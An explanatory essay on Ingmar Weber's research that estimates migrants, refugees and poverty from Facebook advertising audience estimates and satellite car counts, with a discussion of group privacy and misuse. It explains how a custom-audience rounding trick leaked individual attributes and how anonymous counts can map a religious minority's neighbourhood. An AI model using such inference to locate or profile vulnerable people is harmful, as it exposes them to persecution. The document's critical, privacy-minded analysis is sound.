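# Ingmar Weber on the ethics of digital trace data and AI for vulnerable populations

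## Weber's work and how advertising data count people

Ingmar Weber is a German computer scientist who estimates migration, displacement, poverty and internet access from data that companies collected for other purposes. He took his doctorate at Saarland University in 2007 and later worked at Yahoo Research in Barcelona, where he and the demographer Emilio Zagheni estimated migration from where people sent e-mail. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *You are where you e-mail* (2012), they took messages from 43 million anonymous Yahoo accounts, inferred each sender's country from the IP address (the network address of the sending device), and counted a lasting change of country as a move. Weber joined the Qatar Computing Research Institute in 2012 and directed its social computing research from 2017, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt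 Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2023*. He returned to Saarland in 2022. Saarland University describes his group's subject as "societal computing", which covers both the computational study of social phenomena (computing of society) and the use of computer-based methods to support social development (computing for society).

Weber works with United Nations agencies and aid organisations, so many of his estimates concern people in precarious situations. An estimate that helps an agency find refugees may also help a government that wants to keep them out. Rampazzo, Rango and Weber (2023), in *New Migration Data*, warn that methods like theirs could be used to limit migrants' freedom and rights. Judging the danger or the benefit requires knowing what the data contain and how researchers use them to estimate numbers of people.

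Weber's work uses digital trace data, the records people leave when they use online services and devices, which researchers reuse to study something else. Such reuse is older than computers. John Graunt built his life table of 1662 from London's Bills of Mortality, a public health record, to infer the size of the city's population. Migration researchers have particular reason to try digital trace data because official figures arrive months or years late and countries define migrants differently, although the United Nations recommends counting people who leave their country of usual residence for at least twelve months.

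### How a platform makes an audience estimate

Facebook earns most of its money by selling advertisements aimed at narrowly chosen groups, and it keeps a profile of every user to do this. Weber (2022), in *Tapping into Facebook’s Advertising Audience Estimates*, sorts the attributes in these profiles into three kinds. Users declare some, such as age, gender, education and home town. Technical attributes, which he calls metadata, come from the device and its connection, and include the type of phone, the mobile network and the location. The platform infers the rest from a user's behaviour or contacts. These inferred attributes include interests and the attribute that matters most for migration research, whether the user has lived in another country.

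Researchers use some of these attributes only as proxies for things they cannot measure directly. Facebook does not report its users' incomes, for example, but Apple phones are more common in wealthier areas, so researchers can use the share of users who own one as an indicator of wealth.

A researcher enters a set of criteria on the page where advertisers plan their campaigns. Weber's example is women aged 25 to 29 who live in London, used to live in Poland and own an Apple device. This query uses all three kinds of attribute: declared (age and gender), technical (location and device) and inferred (having lived in Poland). Facebook reported that 2,600 monthly active users matched. This number is an audience estimate, the number of users that a platform says match the criteria. The platform shows it before anyone buys an advertisement, so the researcher can record it without paying.

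*Using Advertising Audience Estimates to Improve Global Development Statistics* (Weber, Kashyap and Zagheni, 2018) gives the example of men from Germany living in Geneva, for whom Facebook returned a figure of 1,100. Facebook returned only that figure, with no names, profiles or list of members. A program can send the same query for every combination of age, sex, origin and region, and the answers fill a table much like one from a census. The program has to repeat the queries over time because the platform offers no figures for past dates.

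Two safeguards limit how detailed such a table can get. Platforms round their estimates, and they set a reporting floor, the smallest estimate they will show, which in 2018 was between 100 and 1,000 users depending on the platform. Without a floor, somebody could add criteria until only one person matched. The floor also limits research, because researchers cannot distinguish a group just below it from a group of five people or none, and newly arrived refugees in a small town may be too few to reach it. Platforms also offer custom audiences, which advertisers build from lists of known people's names, e-mail addresses or phone numbers. Weber and colleagues state that they never use these. Rounding and floors protect individuals but do much less for group privacy, which is a group's interest in keeping others from locating, profiling or singling it out even when nobody can identify any of its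 members.

Grow, Perrotta and colleagues (2022), including Weber, used a survey to check Facebook's labels in *Is Facebook's advertising data accurate enough for use in social science research?* They ran advertisements in eight countries, each aimed at one sex, age group and region, and asked the people who clicked for their sex, age and region. Across 137,224 completed questionnaires, the answers matched Facebook's label for sex in 98 to 99 percent of cases and for region in 91 to 98 percent. The paper cites earlier studies that found much lower accuracy for other attributes. One found a match of about 13 percent for education in Kenya, and in another only about 23 percent of Americans whom Facebook classed as Black described themselves that way. Users declare their education themselves, so self-declaration does not guarantee accuracy. In a survey that recruited Polish migrants in four European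 countries through Facebook, 96 percent of those who arrived through the advertisements were Polish migrants. This shows that Facebook seldom applies the label wrongly, but not how many Polish migrants never receive it.

### From a biased count to a population estimate

The 1,100 men in Geneva are Facebook accounts, and the number of German men in the city may be quite different. Some of them have no account, some have two, and Facebook will have missed that others used to live in Germany. Weber often calls audience estimates a real-time "census", but in the 2018 paper he and his co-authors say more carefully that the estimates are typically used as an input signal for a regression, a statistical model of how one quantity varies with others.

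Zagheni, Weber and Gummadi (2017), in *Leveraging Facebook’s Advertising Platform to Monitor Stocks of Migrants*, built such a model for the United States. They chose a country with good statistics so that they could measure the bias. They compared Facebook's figures with the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, which they assumed to be unbiased. Overall, Facebook's figures tracked the survey's closely. A straight line relating Facebook's share of migrants from each country in each state to the survey's share accounted for about 94 percent of the variation. Errors appeared when they split the figures by age. Among Mexicans in California, Facebook's figures matched or slightly exceeded the survey's for people in their early twenties or younger, and fell short for older people. The pattern in Texas was almost the same. Filipino men were an exception, with Facebook overcounting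 them at older ages in both states.

The repetition from state to state is what makes correction possible. In simplified notation, the model is:

log(survey count) = constant + b × log(Facebook count) + origin term + age term + error

Each observation is one group, for instance women aged 30 to 34, born in Mexico and living in Texas. The survey count on the left is the official survey's figure for that group, and the Facebook count is the audience estimate for the same group. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so the same equation can cover a group of a thousand and a group of a million. The constant sets the general level of the predictions, and the multiplier b describes how fast the survey count grows with the Facebook count. Zagheni and colleagues estimated b at 0.744, which means that when the Facebook count doubles, the predicted population rises by about two thirds.

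The origin term applies a separate correction for each country of birth, and the age term does the same for each age group. Under the published coefficients, the same Facebook count represents 2.7 times as many migrants aged 55 to 59 as migrants aged 20 to 24, and nearly six times as many people born in China as people born in the United Kingdom. The error term covers what the rest of the equation does not explain.

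To test whether the corrections help in states not used to fit the model, Zagheni and colleagues drew 40 states at random, fitted the model on those, and predicted the number of migrants from each country in the other ten. They repeated this 50 times. A naive model, which used the total Facebook count and ignored age and origin, differed from the survey figure by 56 percent on average. Adding age and origin reduced the average error to 37 percent.

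This is an improvement, but the error is still large. If a state has 10,000 residents from some country, a typical prediction will be off by 3,700. The error can be this large despite the 94 percent above because a few very large groups can dominate the fit of a straight line, whereas an average of percentage errors gives small and large communities equal weight. The percentage error is therefore more relevant to a humanitarian agency looking for a small community. The test conditions were also favorable, because all the states belong to one country and the model could learn from 40 of them where a good survey existed. Zagheni and colleagues expect the greatest benefit in developing countries without such surveys, where researchers have the least data to calibrate against.

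### Who is missing, and when correction works

Online data leave out people who do not use the platform. Weber and colleagues call this selection bias, and note that such data tend to represent the well-off better than the people most in need. In countries where fewer women than men used Google+, a now-closed social network, its female users had a higher online status than its male users. Anyone who took those women as typical would have concluded that women were doing well. Palotti, Adler and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring of the Venezuelan exodus through Facebook’s advertising platform*, found that Facebook overcounted Venezuelans in Colombia as a whole but undercounted them in some of the poorer departments.

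Weber and his co-authors give two reasons for continuing to use such data. First, a group's absence can be what a researcher wants to measure. In October 2018 Facebook had 40 million female and 133 million male users in India, but equal numbers of women and men in Belgium, a difference that is useful to someone studying women's access to the internet. Second, as the American study illustrates, a regression can use an unrepresentative count if its errors are consistent. If Facebook always misses half of a group, a researcher can double the number.

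The method therefore depends on the bias being regular. In *Demographic research with non-representative internet data*, Zagheni and Weber (2015) describe what researchers can do with and without "ground truth", meaning reliable figures to check against. With ground truth, researchers can calibrate the online data against official statistics, as in the American study. Without it, Zagheni and Weber propose comparing trends instead of estimating absolute numbers, using a method called difference in differences. Suppose that Facebook's coverage of migrants grows by 10 percent in each of two regions over a year, and that the count of migrants rises by 10 percent in one region and 32 percent in the other. The migrant population of the second region has then grown by 20 percent relative to the first. The calculation doesn't require knowing what share of migrants Facebook covered in either region,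 but it assumes that coverage changed equally in both. Where bias varies unpredictably and no ground truth exists, Zagheni and Weber say the problem is beyond the scope of their paper. Both conditions could easily hold when people suddenly flee a poor country at war.

The bias can change over time, even when nobody moves. Alexander, Polimis and Zagheni (2020), in *Combining social media and survey data to nowcast migrant stocks*, estimated the bias for the United States once, from a first wave of Facebook data and the 2016 survey, and used the result to adjust later waves. This works as long as Facebook keeps labelling people in the same way, but Rampazzo and colleagues report that the category "Expat from country x" became people who "used to live in country x", with no time span attached. They also report that a break in the series in March 2019 lowered the worldwide number of migrants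 on the platform. Zagheni and colleagues had anticipated in 2017 that such models might need regular recalibration, which requires new official data.

It can also fail between countries. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, face this problem even though they have individual records that outsiders lack. In poorer countries, wealthier people are more likely both to use Facebook and to migrate, as Chi, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring global migration flows using online data*. Dividing the number of migrants on Facebook by the share of the population that uses it therefore gives too high a figure. Weighting by national income as well as Facebook use cut the gap between the paper's estimates and Sweden's official ones by about 53 percent. But the same weighting undercounts migration from Samoa to New Zealand, because an unusual policy lets a much broader range of Samoans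 migrate.

The most demanding test of the approach so far is *Mapping subnational gender gaps in internet and mobile adoption* (Breen, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2025), which Weber co-wrote. It combines Facebook user counts with satellite and development data, calibrated on household surveys from 33 countries, to estimate internet and mobile phone use in 2,075 regions of 117 low- and middle-income countries. More than 80 of these countries have no regional survey of their own. To test how well the model works in such countries, the researchers removed one surveyed country at a time, fitted the model on the others and predicted the regions of the missing one. The predictions were close to the surveys for levels of use, but less close for the gap between women and men. They were much worse for changes over time, with correlations of only 0.21 to 0.38 between predicted and surveyed change, partly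 because of noise in the surveys. This is better evidence than the American study that a correction can work in a country without survey data. It does not extend to migration, because a war or a new visa rule can change within weeks who leaves.

Weber and colleagues warn of the "streetlight effect", in which researchers study an issue because data on it are available and neglect more pressing ones. Regression cannot correct that choice. Their example is life below water, a United Nations development goal on which advertising data offer little information. They do not want anyone to stop collecting traditional statistics, and they add that data "cannot replace moral judgement on which actions to take". An example closer to their own work is Facebook's list of advertising categories. In 2017 it let advertisers target migrants from 52 countries and territories of origin, including Austria, Singapore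 and Hong Kong. The list did not include Syria, Afghanistan or South Sudan, then the three largest sources of refugees in the world.

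## How counts without names can expose a group

A count of Syrians by district shows roughly where Syrians live, and anyone with a Facebook account could request such counts. In *Standing up to Big Data* (2020), a Doha Debates podcast episode, Weber said that he saw no direct way to identify or track a single user through work like his, and that he worried more about harm to groups. For example, somebody could use Facebook to count the people interested in Jewish holidays in each part of Germany and map the results. He did not think that any minority in Germany was in imminent danger, least of all from the government, but he warned that this might not be true elsewhere. He recalled that when he presented his work at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, a research centre, the first response was "now show me a map of the Rohingyas". The Rohingya are the Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army drove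 into Bangladesh in 2017. Weber told the story as a warning and did not say whether he could have drawn the map.

In their 2018 paper, Weber and colleagues wrote that somebody could abuse the platform to map the density of users with interests such as "Jewish prayer" or "gay bar". They called such group profiling harder to address than threats to individual privacy. In an undated abstract for a later talk, *Collected for Profit, Repurposed for Social Good*, Weber adds that discussions focused on individual privacy often give too little attention to the risk of identifying vulnerable groups.

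### What rounding and the floor protect

Rounding and the reporting floor are related to k-anonymity, which requires each person in a dataset to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. The protection works only if the person querying the data doesn't already know who is in the group.

Custom audiences broke that condition, because the advertiser supplied the names. The advertising agency PMG (2018) described how the leak worked. Suppose a platform rounds to the nearest hundred, and an attacker has assembled a list of e-mail addresses whose estimate is just below the point where the displayed figure jumps from 1,000 to 1,100. The attacker adds one more person and asks how many people on the list have a certain attribute. The figure jumps only if the new person has the attribute. Facebook offered more than 1,200 attributes at the time, so an attacker could repeat the test and learn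 a great deal about one person. Weber and colleagues cite Giridhari Venkatadri and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that earlier versions of the platform leaked personal information through custom audiences. Facebook withdrew the estimates for such lists after learning of the problem.

Ordinary audience estimates involve no list of names, and Weber and colleagues compare their risks to those of published population figures for census tracts, which are small statistical areas. But a census office publishes a fixed set of tables, while an advertiser can keep changing the criteria and requesting new estimates, so Weber and colleagues could not rule out that a skilled attacker might work out an individual's attributes. They do not describe such an attack, but in the simplest version, an attacker would compare the counts for two large groups that differ by one person, for instance the users inside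 two circles on a map that differ by one house. Rounding hides most differences of one, but the attacker could keep adjusting the criteria until the difference fell across a rounding boundary.

### A map made of large numbers

The floor protects a group much less when its members live close together. In an invented example, a city has four neighbourhoods, and a platform rounds its estimates to the nearest hundred and shows nothing below 1,000. The platform labels half of a religious minority as interested in the minority's main holiday, and wrongly gives the same label to 2 percent of everyone else.

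| Neighbourhood | All users | Users with the label | Share with the label | Actual members among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Town | 50,000 | 13,000 | 26% | 25,000 |
| Hillside | 80,000 | 3,500 | 4.4% | 4,000 |
| Station | 70,000 | 1,700 | 2.4% | 700 |
| Harbour | 60,000 | 1,200 | 2% | 0 |

The person requesting the counts sees every column except the last. All the counts clear the floor. The label misses half the minority, and everyone it marks in Harbour is marked wrongly, but the map still shows plainly that the minority lives in Old Town. Somebody who knows the two error rates can also calculate the minority's share of Old Town's users as (26 − 2) / (50 − 2), or 50 percent, which is correct. Demographers correct regular errors in much the same way when they turn Facebook counts into population estimates. A police force planning raids could use the same calculation as an aid agency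 planning a clinic.

Everyone in this example is still anonymous, but a mob can attack people without knowing their names if it knows which street they live on. The map also endangers people who never gave the platform any data, including members of the minority without an account and neighbours who belong to another religion. A resident of Old Town who deletes her account changes almost nothing. The 700 members in Station are safer because they are too few to distinguish from errors in the counts.

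Turper (2023), in *Big Data in Migration Research*, warns that publishing where displaced people live or how they move during a civil conflict can expose them to persecution. Even in a country at peace, migrants whose daily routines are known can become easy targets when tensions with their neighbours turn violent.

### Syrian refugees in Lebanon

In *Using Facebook advertising data to describe the socio-economic situation of Syrian refugees*, Fatehkia, del Villar and colleagues (2022), including Weber, tried to find out where in Lebanon the refugees were poorest, even though Facebook did not list Syria. About 1.5 million Syrians were sheltering in Lebanon. In 2019, only 44 percent of the refugee families eligible for a form of cash assistance received it, because the data did not capture the rest.

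By November 2019, when the team collected its data, Facebook's list had grown to 89 countries of origin but still did not include Syria. The researchers therefore started with everyone in Lebanon whom Facebook classed as living outside their home country. They kept the Arabic speakers and removed those from the eight Arabic-speaking countries that Facebook did list, such as Jordan and Morocco. This left 720,000 users. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, had 916,113 Syrians on its register, and Lebanon had allowed no new registrations since 2015. The 720,000 must also include some people from other Arabic-speaking countries missing from Facebook's list, such as Iraq and Egypt. Fatehkia and colleagues thought it plausible that a considerable proportion of these users were Syrian refugees, because Syrians made up nearly a quarter of Lebanon's population.

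The team used phones as a proxy for income. For each of six regions, it calculated the share of these users with an Apple device and compared it with the refugees' poverty rate in a household survey. The correlation was −0.97, so regions with a higher share of Apple devices tended to have lower poverty rates. The team then predicted poverty and income in each region from lines fitted to the other five. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in poverty and 80 percent of the variation in income.

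Six regions are very few, as the paper acknowledges. The phones of the host population predicted the refugees' poverty almost as well, with a correlation of −0.96. Refugees were apparently poor where everyone was poor. The good fit is therefore only weak evidence that the team's definition had isolated the refugees.

The method failed at a finer scale. Facebook listed 770 cities in Lebanon, of which only 49 had more than 1,000 users in the refugee group. For the others it reported 1,000, whether the true number was 900 or zero. The team matched 24 localities with official records and found no correlation between the numbers of registered refugees and Facebook users, probably because Facebook does not disclose where it draws a city's boundaries. Location data for Beirut were also erratic. Facebook reported 2,400 users within a mile of one point and 695,000 within a mile of another point 44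 metres away.

The model also got the change in poverty wrong. Between November 2019 and July 2020 the share of refugee users with Apple devices rose slightly, so the model would have predicted that poverty fell. According to the refugee survey, the share of households in extreme poverty rose from 55 percent in 2019 to 89 percent in 2020. The ranking of the regions was more accurate, and Fatehkia and colleagues point out that a ranking is often enough for deciding where to send aid. Men also outnumbered women in the counts by more than two to one, and people with a college degree were probably overrepresented.

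The study suggests that leaving a sensitive group off a platform's list makes it harder to count but does not hide it, because anyone can estimate its size by taking a larger group and subtracting the parts that the platform does name. The estimates worked best for regions, where they revealed little about the refugees' whereabouts because UNHCR already had regional counts. In smaller places, the floor and the noise would have hindered both an aid worker and a persecutor, but probably the aid worker more. The aid worker is looking for uncounted families who may be scattered over hundreds of places below the floor, while a persecutor can choose one of the 49 cities above it and may not care much if the count is wrong. Inaccurate counts can still lead to people being hurt, including people outside the group.

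### Exclusion by proxy, and what Meta removed

Advertisers who can target a group can also exclude it. Weber and colleagues note that advertisers could use interests closely correlated with race to keep some people from seeing ads for housing, jobs or financial services. Advertisers once hardly needed such proxies. According to Dent's (2025) *Profiling by Proxy*, a report for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "Ethnic Affinities" such as African American or Hispanic. Facebook answered that the category reflected the pages and posts users engaged with and did not record their race.

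In 2019 Facebook settled with a group of American civil rights organisations and restricted targeting for housing, employment and credit ads, which it now treats as special categories. According to SmallBizClub, Facebook stopped advertisers in the United States from targeting these ads by age, gender or postal code and from excluding interests, and required them to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. The radius matters because where people live can reveal their race. Dent found that advertisers could still target these ads by language, which can indicate ethnicity or national origin, and by some interests that suggest a low income.

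Discrimination can also occur when the advertiser does not target a particular group. Dent reports that in 2020 the research organisation AlgorithmWatch placed job advertisements in five European countries without aiming them at either sex. Facebook showed the one for truck drivers in Germany to more than 4,500 men and fewer than 400 women, and one for childcare workers to nearly 6,500 women and about 250 men, because its software had predicted who was likely to respond. Limits on what advertisers may select cannot prevent this, and Meta is giving its software a larger role. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) explains that automated audience selection has been the default for new campaigns in the special categories since July 2026. The default does not apply if the advertiser narrows the audience, and the advertiser must then expressly turn automated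 selection on or off.

Outside the special categories, Meta has removed many of the interests that worried Weber. In *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*, Chen (2021) announced that Meta would remove options that people might consider sensitive because they refer to health, race or ethnicity, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Her examples include "LGBT culture" and "Jewish holidays", the interest from Weber's interview. After that change, anyone trying to draw his map of Germany would have needed to use a different interest.

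Substitutes were easy to find. For The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022), journalists used Facebook's audience estimates to measure how far related interests overlapped, then checked which ones were still available. Facebook had removed "BET", the name of a television channel aimed at Black Americans, but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", with a 99 percent overlap. It had also removed "Gay pride", but an advertiser could reach more than 13 million of the same users through "RuPaul's Drag Race". Facebook removed several of these substitutes after the journalists asked about them. The recruiter for a medical research group that studies gay and bisexual men said that the group had responded to the original removals by switching to pop culture references such as "RuPaul's Drag Race", and that the change had made his work more complicated without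 achieving anything.

Meta has narrowed the options several times since. MediaPost's *Meta To Remove More Detailed Targeting Options Deemed 'Sensitive'* reports that it removed more sensitive interests from January 2024. Swipe Insight's *Meta Removes Detailed Targeting Exclusions from Ad Platform* reports that it also stopped advertisers from excluding people by interest or behaviour, even when they only request an estimate. They can still exclude a custom audience. The query from the Lebanon study would presumably fail under this rule, but anyone could request the total and the named groups separately and subtract, with some extra rounding error.

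In October 2025 Meta began merging related interests, while promising to keep "a wide variety" of them, according to Jain (2025), in *Introducing Graph API v24.0 and Marketing API v24.0*. It also began blocking custom audiences that suggest a particular illness or financial status. Other custom audiences remain available, and advertisers can still assemble a group from harmless-looking parts. The British Home Office has combined interests, behaviours and languages in this way to reach likely refugees with deterrent advertising, according to Open Rights Group's *New report*.

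Researchers have also lost data for reasons unrelated to privacy. In July 2026 Meta began to withdraw its estimates of daily active users because, according to Farah and Jain, it had retired the service that produced them. Weber had presented work in 2022 that used daily figures to follow Facebook use among women aged 15 to 19.

### Whose privacy is it?

Weber uses "group privacy" without defining it, and in one sentence of the interview he moves from that term to "potential group harm". Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define the idea more exactly. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) argue that data protection law is built around an identifiable person, whose data an organisation collects and whose interests it may damage. Analysts who work with large-scale data often have no interest in that person. They sort people into types, such as dog owners or likely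 migrants, and governments and companies then act on the type. Linnet Taylor writes in her own chapter that such analysis may let an individual hide in the crowd but cannot hide the crowd. Weber's map of Jewish holidays illustrates this.

The book distinguishes between "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' privacy, and "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as a whole, as a pile can be heavy although each thing in it is light. On the first view, wronging the group means wronging the people in it. Weber's examples require only this view. Jews, gay people and the Rohingya existed as groups before Facebook did, and a map of where they live threatens the safety of the people in those groups.

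One objection to the second view is that many groups exist only because somebody chose a criterion, and change whenever the criterion changes. Their members may not know that they belong to them and so can hardly object to what others do with the group, which makes it seem odd to say that the group has a right. Taylor and colleagues accept this description of groups but argue that they can still have a right to privacy. In their view, all groups result from choosing some property as the relevant one, and the technology that assembles a group can infringe its privacy in the same act. The members of a group that somebody has silently profiled and targeted don't need to know this for the group to have a right to privacy.

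That reply is sound as far as it goes, since a person whose letters the police secretly open is wronged whether or not she finds out. But she can complain once she does, while the members of an assembled group may never learn that they have been wronged. Taylor herself observes that nobody has a duty to inform them while they remain anonymous, and that it is practically impossible to establish whether a given person has suffered from the misuse. European human rights law offers them little help, because the European Court of Human Rights has come to treat privacy as a matter for individuals and does not let groups complain as groups. Such a group can therefore be wronged, but it remains unclear who could act on its behalf.

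Weber's own work raises the same difficulty, though his examples avoid it. The group "Arabic speakers in Lebanon who live outside their home country and do not come from eight listed countries" did not exist until a research team wrote the query. An Iraqi in Beirut may be counted as a Syrian refugee and has no way of finding out.

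## Humanitarian benefit, misuse and the cost of leaving data unused

Weber responds to such dangers by arguing that leaving data unused can also hurt people. When the host of the Doha Debates podcast asked him how he reconciled the risks with the rewards, he proposed considering "the risk of missed use" alongside the risk of misuse. His strongest example is the 2020 study of Venezuelans abroad that he co-wrote.

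### Counting Venezuelans

By February 2019 about 3.4 million people who had left Venezuela were living elsewhere in Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2018 Colombia tried to count those on its territory with a voluntary register, staffing a thousand posts for 61 days. Many migrants without legal status saw no benefit in signing up.

For *Monitoring of the Venezuelan exodus through Facebook’s advertising platform*, Palotti and colleagues asked Facebook how many users aged 13 or over had once lived in Venezuela and now lived in each of 17 countries. Some migrants have no account, so the team also calculated a figure corrected for Facebook's reach:

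corrected count = Facebook users from Venezuela ÷ share of the host country's population on Facebook

If 60 percent of a country's residents use Facebook, the correction turns 300,000 Venezuelan accounts into an estimate of 500,000 people. This assumes that Venezuelans are as likely to use Facebook as their hosts. Earlier work had suggested that migrants in Latin America use it more, which would make the corrected figure too high, so the team treated the raw count as a lower bound and the corrected count as an upper bound. The raw count may also be too high. In Chile in November 2018, it was 260,000, while the official estimate was 108,000. Officials may have missed more than half of the Venezuelans, but Facebook's label would also cover Chileans who had lived in Venezuela and come home.

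Across the 17 countries, Facebook counted 3.2 million people in January 2019, compared with 2.7 million in figures compiled by R4V, the agencies' joint coordination platform. The correlation was .99, but as in the American study, a few very large groups can dominate such a figure. The rank correlation of .79 is more informative, and means that roughly nine in ten pairs of countries were in the same order in both lists.

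Agreement was weaker inside Colombia, with a correlation of .57 across 31 departments and a rank correlation of .71. In Bogotá, Facebook counted 490,000 people and the register 43,000. Part of the gap may be because Colombia had opened only 59 registration posts there, compared with 223 in the border department of Norte de Santander. Like Fatehkia and colleagues in Lebanon, Palotti and colleagues argue that the ranking is useful even if the totals are wrong. But comparing two counts that differ by a factor of eleven cannot establish which is closer to the truth.

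The study offered the most new information in places that had no other figures, so nobody could check its results there. In Brazil, for example, about 75 percent of the Venezuelans on Facebook were in two northern border states, 12 percent in São Paulo and 5 percent in Rio de Janeiro.

In his keynote talk *From Satellites to Social Media*, Weber (2025) quoted staff of two agencies on how they used the results. Rebeca Moreno Jimenez, UNHCR's lead data scientist, said the agency had "relied on" the analysis for Venezuela, and that knowing where people are concentrated lets agencies provide aid and protection there. Natalia Adler, formerly of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, said the results had helped widen the geographical scope of its work. She said they had also shown that the crisis was national in scale, which mattered for campaigns against xenophobia that UNICEF developed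 with Facebook chatbots. Adler co-wrote the study, and her statement repeats a passage from it, so it is not independent confirmation.

These statements are good evidence that agencies used the counts, but they do not show that any Venezuelan received food or shelter sooner. Showing that would require comparing areas where an agency planned with the counts to similar areas where it did not, or at least tracing one decision that the counts changed and its results. A high correlation with official figures does not show it either, because Facebook counts that matched the official ones exactly would give an agency no reason to change its plans unless they arrived earlier.

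### The German census and "Fortress Europe"

In the same keynote, Weber warned that counting people can help a government kill them. One of his slides describes the census that Germany's new Nazi government announced in April 1933, which used IBM's punch-card technology. According to the slide, the number of Jews "identified based on ancestry" rose from 500,000 to 2 million as a result. He then asked whether researchers could map the Rohingya, or Mexicans in the United States. His own study with Zagheni and Gummadi had counted Mexicans by state in 2017, though it did not distinguish who had legal status. On the next slide he asks who benefits, and pairs the phrase "Fortress Europe", a critical name for the European Union's efforts to keep migrants out, with a recruitment page of Frontex, the Union's border agency. He does not claim on the slide that Frontex uses his methods.

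The census figures on the slide match a claim in Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), but the historical record contradicts them. The June 1933 census asked about religion, not ancestry, and counted about 505,000 Jews, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Germany*. The census did not ask about Jewish grandparents until May 1939. *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, Zimmermann's paper from the German Federal Archives, gives the official result as 318,320 people with at least one Jewish grandparent. Many Jews had emigrated by then, but estimates by ancestry for the early Nazi years are also far below two million. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency gave 660,000 in *Only 660,000 Non-Aryans in Germany and of These 500,000 Official Jews*, and the statistician Friedrich Burgdörfer estimated 850,000, according to a text on the history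 website PHDN.

It is also uncertain how much the census contributed to the murders. Historians have often suspected that officials used the 1939 answers to prepare deportations. Zimmermann considers this unproven and rather unlikely, because the cards did not reach the police registration offices until the spring of 1941. Officials had other ways of finding Jews, including tax returns, synagogue membership lists and mandatory police registration, according to About Holocaust's *How did the Germans know who was Jewish*. The historian David Cesarani, reviewing Black's book for Times Higher Education, objected that the machines "only processed faster the existing data that humans collected".

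Weber's warning can still hold despite these corrections. The German authorities had promised to use the 1939 cards only for statistics, and people could return them in sealed envelopes. Officials nevertheless passed the cards of households with a Jewish grandparent to the police registration offices, and then to the office that certified people's ancestry. The state broke its promise about how it would use the count, but the case is an imperfect parallel for audience estimates because the cards contained names and addresses.

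### Advertisements against migrants

In a case that did not involve Weber's work, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, ran Facebook advertisements in 2021 and 2022 to deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats, according to Morning Star's *'Turning the migrant crisis into a marketplace'*. The advertisements showed sinking boats, search dogs and military-style drones.

Facebook has no category for refugees in Calais, so the Home Office and its contractors combined other targeting criteria to reach them. New Lines Magazine's *The UK Uses Targeted Facebook Ads To Deter Migrants*, written by an academic who studied the campaigns, reproduces several of the profiles. One selected Arabic speakers travelling through towns near the Channel who had shown an interest in topics such as Syrian cuisine or the Afghan cricket team. Another selected Pashto speakers in Brussels who were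 away from their family or home town. Adding "away from family" to a profile of Arabic speakers who had just been in Brussels cut the audience from 500,000 people to 5,000. Demographers narrow their queries in the same way. Despite this targeting, the campaign reached people as far away as Mexico and Jordan.

*Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that British public bodies build "patchwork profiles" partly because Meta has restricted targeting by protected characteristics.

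Byline Times reported in *Home Office Creating New ‘Digital Hostile Environment’ with Targeted Social Media Ads* (2023) that the Home Office spent more than £2.6 million on social media campaigns about immigration in 35 countries between 2019 and 2023. The Home Office told the newspaper that it no longer targeted people by interest and had a duty to warn them about the crossing and the smugglers' lies. A truthful warning about a deadly journey could help its readers. Ben Collier, who led the research, says that refugees on the French coast already know the dangers, that the advertisements frighten them without changing their plans, and that Arabic-speaking residents of Belgium and France receive the same threats. Neither side cites figures on how many people changed their minds.

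UNICEF ran campaigns against xenophobia on Facebook, the same platform the Home Office used to try to frighten migrants. Open Rights Group also found a criminal advertisement there for forged European identity documents and British passports, aimed at men in nine countries. Neither the Home Office nor the forgers needed to know how many migrants there were, because Facebook would deliver their messages anyway. These cases show that the advertising system is dual use, but they are therefore weaker evidence that Weber's population estimates are dangerous.

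### Counting cars from space

Weber's satellite work can cover people who have never had a Facebook account. In *Estimation of internal displacement in Ukraine from satellite-based car detections* (2024), Rufener, Ofli and colleagues, including Weber, used software to count cars in satellite images of Ukrainian cities from before and after Russia's 2022 invasion. They then estimated population from the car counts in two ways. The ratio method assumes that population changes in proportion to cars, so an area that had 1,000 residents and 100 cars in 2019 would have 600 residents if 60 cars remain. The regression method fits a curve to all the one-kilometre squares in a city, which pulls every estimate towards the city's average and so predicts smaller changes.

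The two methods can disagree badly. In March 2022 Mariupol had lost more than 88 percent of its population according to the ratio method, but only 30 percent according to the regression. For every 100,000 original residents, an aid agency would have to feed fewer than 12,000 people by the first estimate and about 70,000 by the second. Both methods showed a general movement from east to west. Pictures were also scarce, and the team could use only 534 of the 1,009 images it collected of 61 cities. It could estimate displacement for 43 cities.

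Detecting the cars is the easier part when images are sharp. In an example from Weber's keynote, the software found 46 of the 56 cars a person had marked, and marked two things that were not cars. Its precision, the share of detections that were correct, was .96, and its recall, the share of real cars it found, was .82. Results are worse in the Middle East, where researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute trained a detector on local images. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, a 2025 overview in Communications of the ACM, reports a precision of .89 and a recall of .68, compared with .57 and .20 for an older model. If a city had 1,000 visible cars, the new detector would find 680 of them and add about 84 false detections, giving a count of about 764. As with Facebook's coverage, a constant shortfall would not distort a comparison over time, but smoke or rubble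 could change the shortfall.

The institute's researchers applied the detector to 1,818 images of 28 Syrian cities and compared the car counts with reports of displacement. In Al-Bab, for instance, the number of cars fell after a battle began in November 2016 and rose again after it ended. Such matches are suggestive, but counts also change for other reasons, and one drop in Aleppo occurred because the image covered less of the city. The method also misses people who flee on foot, as many Venezuelans did.

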